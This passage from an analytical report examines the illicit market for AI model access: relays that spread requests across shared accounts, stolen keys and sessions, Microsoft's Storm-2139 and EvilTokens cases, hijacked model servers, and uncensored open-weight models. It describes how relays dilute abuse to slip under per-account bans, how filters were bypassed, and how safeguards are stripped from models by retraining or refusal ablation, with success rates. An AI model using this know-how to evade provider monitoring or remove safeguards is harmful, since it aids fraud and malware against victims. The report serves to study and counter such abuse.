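A provider could also leave a suspicious account open and give it worse answers. The reseller's customers would complain or leave, and the reseller might not realise that the provider had identified the account. Police did something similar when they secretly ran the Hansa market while criminals kept using it. However, if the provider had misidentified an honest customer as a reseller, that customer would unknowingly be paying for a worse product.

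### What the provider cannot see

A provider sees activity by account, but a relay's customers share accounts. Suppose a provider bans any account that sends three requests for malware in a month. Someone who sends ten such requests in a month from a personal account will lose it. If a relay spreads the same ten requests randomly over 100 accounts, the chance that any account will send three or more of them is only about 1 per cent.

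This protects the individual customer better than it protects the relay. If 45 customers each send ten such requests, the 100 accounts send an average of 4.5 each, and the provider will ban about 83 of them. The relay's honest customers may then lose their service too. A relay that mainly sells cheap tokens to programmers therefore has a reason to turn criminals away, although it would have to read its customers' requests to find them.

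When malware steals a logged-in session, as Ofonagoro describes in *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (2026), the theft is difficult to detect because the account has a real owner and a normal payment history. The account looks even more trustworthy if Anthropic has checked the owner's identity. A sudden jump in usage may reveal the theft, but honest companies also use far more tokens when they launch a new product.

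Each provider also sees only the requests it receives. Okta found that the more sophisticated sellers use software that connects to several providers, which reduces disruption when one closes an account. To that provider, the seller appears to have stopped operating. Even a single model can have several suppliers, since Amazon and Google both offer Claude through their own clouds. Okta told Amazon and Google about the apparent abuse of their startup credits, and told Anthropic about the resale services it had found, but doesn't say whether any of the three companies closed the accounts.

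Visa could trace a spammer's payment to any bank in its network and fine a bank that kept serving spammers. Model providers are less coordinated. Anthropic can close accounts on its own service, but it can't make OpenAI close one, and neither company can switch off an open-weight model that a seller has already downloaded.

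## Where the trade in AI access goes when it is cut off

When a provider bans a reseller's accounts, the requests stop, but the provider can't tell whether the customers gave up or went elsewhere. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, has twice gone further and sued the people behind a service.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen API keys to access its Azure OpenAI Service and of bypassing the filters to make thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

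Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. Malware businesses have long divided the work in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), three of the accused users got into Microsoft's systems but apparently made nothing that broke its content rules, so even in this group some customers may only have wanted free access.

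The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025. Microsoft argued that it could sue in Virginia partly because the group used .org and .net addresses, which are managed by organisations based there. A seller can avoid that link to Virginia by choosing a different domain ending, as some booter operators did after the first wave of seizures.

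In response, members speculated about who the ten defendants were, and someone posted what they said was the real name of a member called "Fiz". Others published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawyers also received emails, including several from suspected members who blamed other members. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing keys. Nobody has verified that number, and the sender may have been a rival.

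In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants:

| Name | Alias | Location given by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Fiz | Iran |
| Alan Krysiak | Drago | United Kingdom |
| Ricky Yuen | cg-dot | Hong Kong |
| Phát Phùng Tấn | Asakuri | Vietnam |

These are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of them for a similar reason. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

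No judgment or arrest seems to have been made public since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases up to June 2026, records arrests over one phishing service and prison sentences over another, but no arrests or prison sentences over Storm-2139. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the judge's name but no outcome.

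Microsoft says that it cut off the group's revenue and that the case was a powerful deterrent. The members' reactions are good evidence of fear and distrust, but Microsoft has published no figures for the group's sales or for misuse of Azure before and after the seizure. Its own complaint gives a reason to expect the trade to move elsewhere. Yuen's software allegedly used what appeared to be stolen Google keys, while Krysiak's and Tấn's could reach Azure and several other companies' AI services. A relay like that can still sell access to the other services if it loses all its Azure keys. Some of the code was also in public repositories, where other people could copy it.

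### EvilTokens

In September 2026 Microsoft took down EvilTokens, a service described in headlines as an AI chatbot for criminals. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that customers paid $1,500 to join and then $500 a month, roughly eight times the price of Jet Night's unlimited plan.

For that money, EvilTokens gave customers phishing emails and web pages, and a way to trick victims into approving a criminal's sign-in to their email account. Its AI tools then summarised and translated the stolen messages, searched them for upcoming payments and suggested whom to impersonate. Microsoft links the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) classes it as phishing-as-a-service, which seems right because the model was only one part of the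 service, and customers were paying for inboxes and a way to make money from them.

It is not entirely clear which models EvilTokens used. A Microsoft spokesperson told Greig that it used several and called OpenAI an important partner in the takedown. The spokesperson declined to say which other AI platforms were involved, which suggests that OpenAI's models were among those used. Some of the work, such as translating emails, may not have needed a jailbreak.

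Microsoft brought the case with Health-ISAC, a non-profit that helps health organisations with cybersecurity. They seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men on suspicion of making articles for use in fraud and of money laundering, then released them on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft alleges that the two men ran the service, and believes that others may have helped.

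No return or successor seems to have become publicly known by early December. Half of the booters that reopened after the 2022 seizures did so within 19 hours, so more than ten weeks without a known return may mean that arresting the alleged operators achieved more than seizing domains would have. But a service that sells through Telegram could come back under a new name and tell only its old customers.

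Those customers will most likely look for another phishing service. Microsoft (2026) describes this pattern in its account of closing Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that had itself attracted attackers after earlier takedowns. EvilTokens launched within weeks of the closure and quickly became one of the largest services of its kind. It may have picked up some of Tycoon's customers, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. Microsoft argues that repeated closures at least stop any one service from staying dominant and make the business more expensive to run.

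EvilTokens therefore reveals little about what buyers of model access do when they lose it.

### Ways around a closure

A seller of model access who loses an account can replace it in several ways, and most of them preserve part of the business.

| Replacement | What the seller keeps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another account with the same provider | Model, jailbreak and customers | The seller pays for a new account |
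| An account with another provider | Customers and most of the software | The jailbreak may not work on the new model |
| A key stolen from a business | Customers, and the model if the key is for the same provider | The victim pays, and can revoke the key |
| A hijacked private server | Customers | The model is whatever the owner installed |
| An open-weight model on rented machines | Customers | No model provider can interfere, but the seller pays for the computing |

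A new account with the same provider is the obvious replacement while accounts are cheap, so shutting down account suppliers should help. In 2023 Microsoft seized the infrastructure of Storm-1152, a business that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, and it says this reduced fraudulent sign-ups by around 60 per cent. It doesn't say how long the reduction lasted, which matters because the sellers of Twitter accounts needed only weeks to restock.

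Some sellers avoid the problem by having customers supply the accounts. One of them sells MONST3R-AI, the autonomous hacking tool that Bitsight found. According to Pogorelec, buyers paste stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys into a control panel, set a spending limit and enter a list of targets. If Anthropic revokes a key, the buyer can replace it with one from Google. The seller runs no model and holds no accounts that a provider could close. The seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines comes from the tool's own dashboard, and Bitsight couldn't verify it.

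Sellers can avoid AI companies entirely by hijacking private servers. Many companies run open-weight models on their own machines, and some leave them open to the internet by mistake. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026), by the AI security company Pillar Security, describes a business that looked for such servers, tested them and resold access at a discount. The server's owner pays for the electricity and hardware, and no AI company reads the requests. However, the server may run a small model that still refuses criminal requests, and the owner can disconnect the server once someone notices the extra traffic.

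### How easy it is to find an uncensored model

The last option in the table depends on a supply of models that don't refuse. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that supply on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, has the same lead author as *Malla*.

In June 2024 the site had about 700,000 models. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so one machine would need more than 13 years to install them all. The researchers instead relied on publishers' descriptions, which usually include which model the publisher started from and what data it was trained on. They turned these descriptions into a network of models and datasets, labelled some of them by hand, and trained software to infer the remaining labels. For example, one model's page had no information about safeguards, but it listed training data full of harmful answers, so the model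 was probably uncensored.

The software examined 17,104 models and flagged 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of the flagged models, chosen at random, and all 84 were uncensored. With a sample of that size, up to 3.5 per cent of the flagged models, or about 400, could still have been flagged wrongly, which would barely change the total.

The meaning of the total is less certain, because three quarters of the flagged models (8,647) are compressed copies of other models, which people make to run on cheaper hardware. That leaves fewer than 3,000 that somebody trained, altered or combined to behave differently, though a criminal needs only one that works.

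The download figures are even harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues report that 25 of the models have each had over a million downloads, and one has had more than 19 million. But that one is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary Mistral AI release that counts as uncensored because it came without safeguards. Most people who downloaded it were probably building something legitimate. One program can also download the same model many times.

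Most of the models are not designed for hacking either. Publishers mention erotic or other adult role-play in their descriptions of 3,446 models, unrestricted coding in 807 and offensive cybersecurity in 413 (under 4 per cent of the total). Of 52 websites that the researchers confirmed were using uncensored models, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers also found 229 free applications using such models on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most were for harmless purposes, and the 14 they classed as malicious were all for adult role-play or stories.

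Removing a model's safeguards works fairly well. Lin and colleagues compared altered models with the originals on a set of harmful requests. Retrained models answered 78 per cent of the requests, while their originals answered 21 per cent. A cheaper method, which disables the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals, raised the rate from 13 to 68 per cent. Even an "uncensored" model can therefore fail to give a usable answer to a quarter or a third of such requests.

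The study's evidence from crime forums is the most relevant to displacement, but it is limited. The researchers searched three forums for the names of the models they had found and, after checking the results by hand, kept 32 listings. Twenty of these promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced members explained how to build a free substitute for products such as WormGPT, and one shared a script for a home-made "DarkGPT". Together, these members recommended 60 different models. A customer who loses a paid service can therefore find instructions for replacing it, though 12 posts are too few to show that many people followed the advice.

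Taking the models down from Hugging Face would also be too late to stop some of them from spreading, because a third of those in the study were already on at least one of five other sites.

### When an open-weight model is a real loss

Buyers who switch from Claude or ChatGPT to an uncensored model usually get fewer refusals but somewhat lower-quality answers. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on the task.

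Suppose a jailbreak works with probability *j*, and a closed model that has been jailbroken completes the task with probability *f*. An open-weight model completes the same task with probability *o*, after allowing for any refusals of its own. The buyer is worse off with the open-weight model if:

*j* × *f* > *o*, or equivalently *j* > *o* / *f*

| Task | Closed model, once jailbroken (*f*) | Open-weight model (*o*) | Switching is a loss if the jailbreak works more than |
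|---|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email | 98% | 95% | 97% of the time |
| Write a simple malicious program | 90% | 60% | 67% of the time |
| Break into a well-defended network | 40% | 5% | 12.5% of the time |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern should hold more widely. Someone who writes phishing emails loses almost nothing by switching to an open-weight model and no longer has to look for jailbreaks. Someone who attacks difficult networks would rather tolerate a jailbreak that fails seven times out of eight, at least if the failures don't get the account banned. Buyers who need no jailbreak, such as a programmer who uses a relay to save money, lose by switching whenever the open-weight model is weaker.

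By late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. A buyer who switches to an open-weight model therefore loses the newest abilities, but the loss on any particular task shrinks as open-weight models improve. A hacking task that only a closed model can do this year may be possible with an open-weight one next year.

The best open-weight models are also too large for most people to run at home. A model's size in gigabytes is roughly its number of parameters in billions, times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Mistral-7B has about 7 billion parameters, so it takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing it to 4 bits reduces that to 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer. A model with 700 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes even after the same compression, so it needs at least five data-centre chips with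 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice more.

A seller who rents eight such chips at an assumed $2.50 an hour each pays $20 an hour, or $14,400 for 30 days, and needs 240 customers at $60 a month to cover it. A buyer who needs the model for one ten-hour job could rent the same chips for $200. The cost of this hardware may explain some of the frustration with offline models that Hughes and colleagues saw on the forums, since members who ran a model on their own computer would have been limited to a small one.

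Buyers can also get open-weight models from relays. Bitsight found that one relay, CloseRouter, listed GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.053 per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the official API. CloseRouter could host GLM itself, as anyone can, but it is hard to see how a seller who pays for the computing could charge 95 per cent less than the official price. Stolen access, free credit or model substitution could explain the price here too. If CloseRouter forwards requests to the official API, its customers still depend on a provider that can ban the account.

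Some evidence suggests that people will pay for a stronger model even when they already have an uncensored one. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service that Lin and colleagues studied, ran its basic chat on two small uncensored models. Its more expensive memberships, at up to $99.99 a month, added stronger models such as GPT-4, but these memberships also included voice calls, so the models may not have been the main attraction. Of the 52 websites, 71 per cent offered at least one closed or censored model alongside the uncensored ones. These businesses used open-weight models more to supplement closed ones than to replace them.

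### Telling displacement from decline

Researchers could count booter attacks every week before and after a seizure. None of the main studies of AI access has measured the market that way around a closure, and it would be harder to do when, for example, a provider bans all of a popular wrapper's accounts.

| Measurement | Customers move to another provider | Customers move to open-weight models | Customers give up |
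|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal requests at the provider that acted | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Criminal requests at other providers | Rise | No change | No change |
| Payments to sellers | Little change | Little change if customers subscribe to a hosted model; fall if they run their own | Fall |

The provider that acted sees the same result in every case, so its own figures can't show where the trade went. Several providers would have to count together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, could each count the weekly requests that contain the hidden instructions a wrapper adds to each message. They would have to start before the ban. Azure normally stores prompts for no more than 30 days, according to Microsoft's complaint, so the text from before the takedown might be gone by the time anyone planned a study.

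Researchers outside the companies could follow cryptocurrency payments to several sellers, as ElBahrawy and colleagues did for dark web markets. They could also set up decoy servers that appear to run an unprotected model and check whether more people try to use them after a ban. Either count would need a comparison, for example with a provider that changed nothing that month.

Researchers could use leaked customer lists to check whether the same people moved between services. Pogorelec mentions a breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 that exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of roughly 19,000 users. If another service's list leaked too, researchers could look for people on both, although careful criminals would use a different address each time. The figure of 19,000 is far higher than most other estimates of customers in this market. It may include people who only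 registered, and it isn't obvious whose customers they were because unrelated sellers share the WormGPT name.

Bitsight's forum data comes closest to measuring movement between the options. Its researchers tracked thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots fell by 8.7 per cent. Bitsight thinks skilled criminals are moving to models that no provider can monitor.

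That may be true of some of them. But talk of jailbreaks grew by about three quarters, and we would expect it to fall if criminals in general were abandoning closed models. AI discussion as a whole grew by 45 per cent, so jailbreaking's share of it rose by about a fifth. More people may be using both kinds of model, or jailbreaks may have become harder to find, prompting more requests for help. We can't tell these explanations apart from counts of posts.

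Customers who run a model themselves would be the hardest to find, because they pay no seller and send nothing to a provider. If 10,000 of them had downloaded Mistral-7B after losing a paid service, they would have added about 0.05 per cent to its 19 million downloads.
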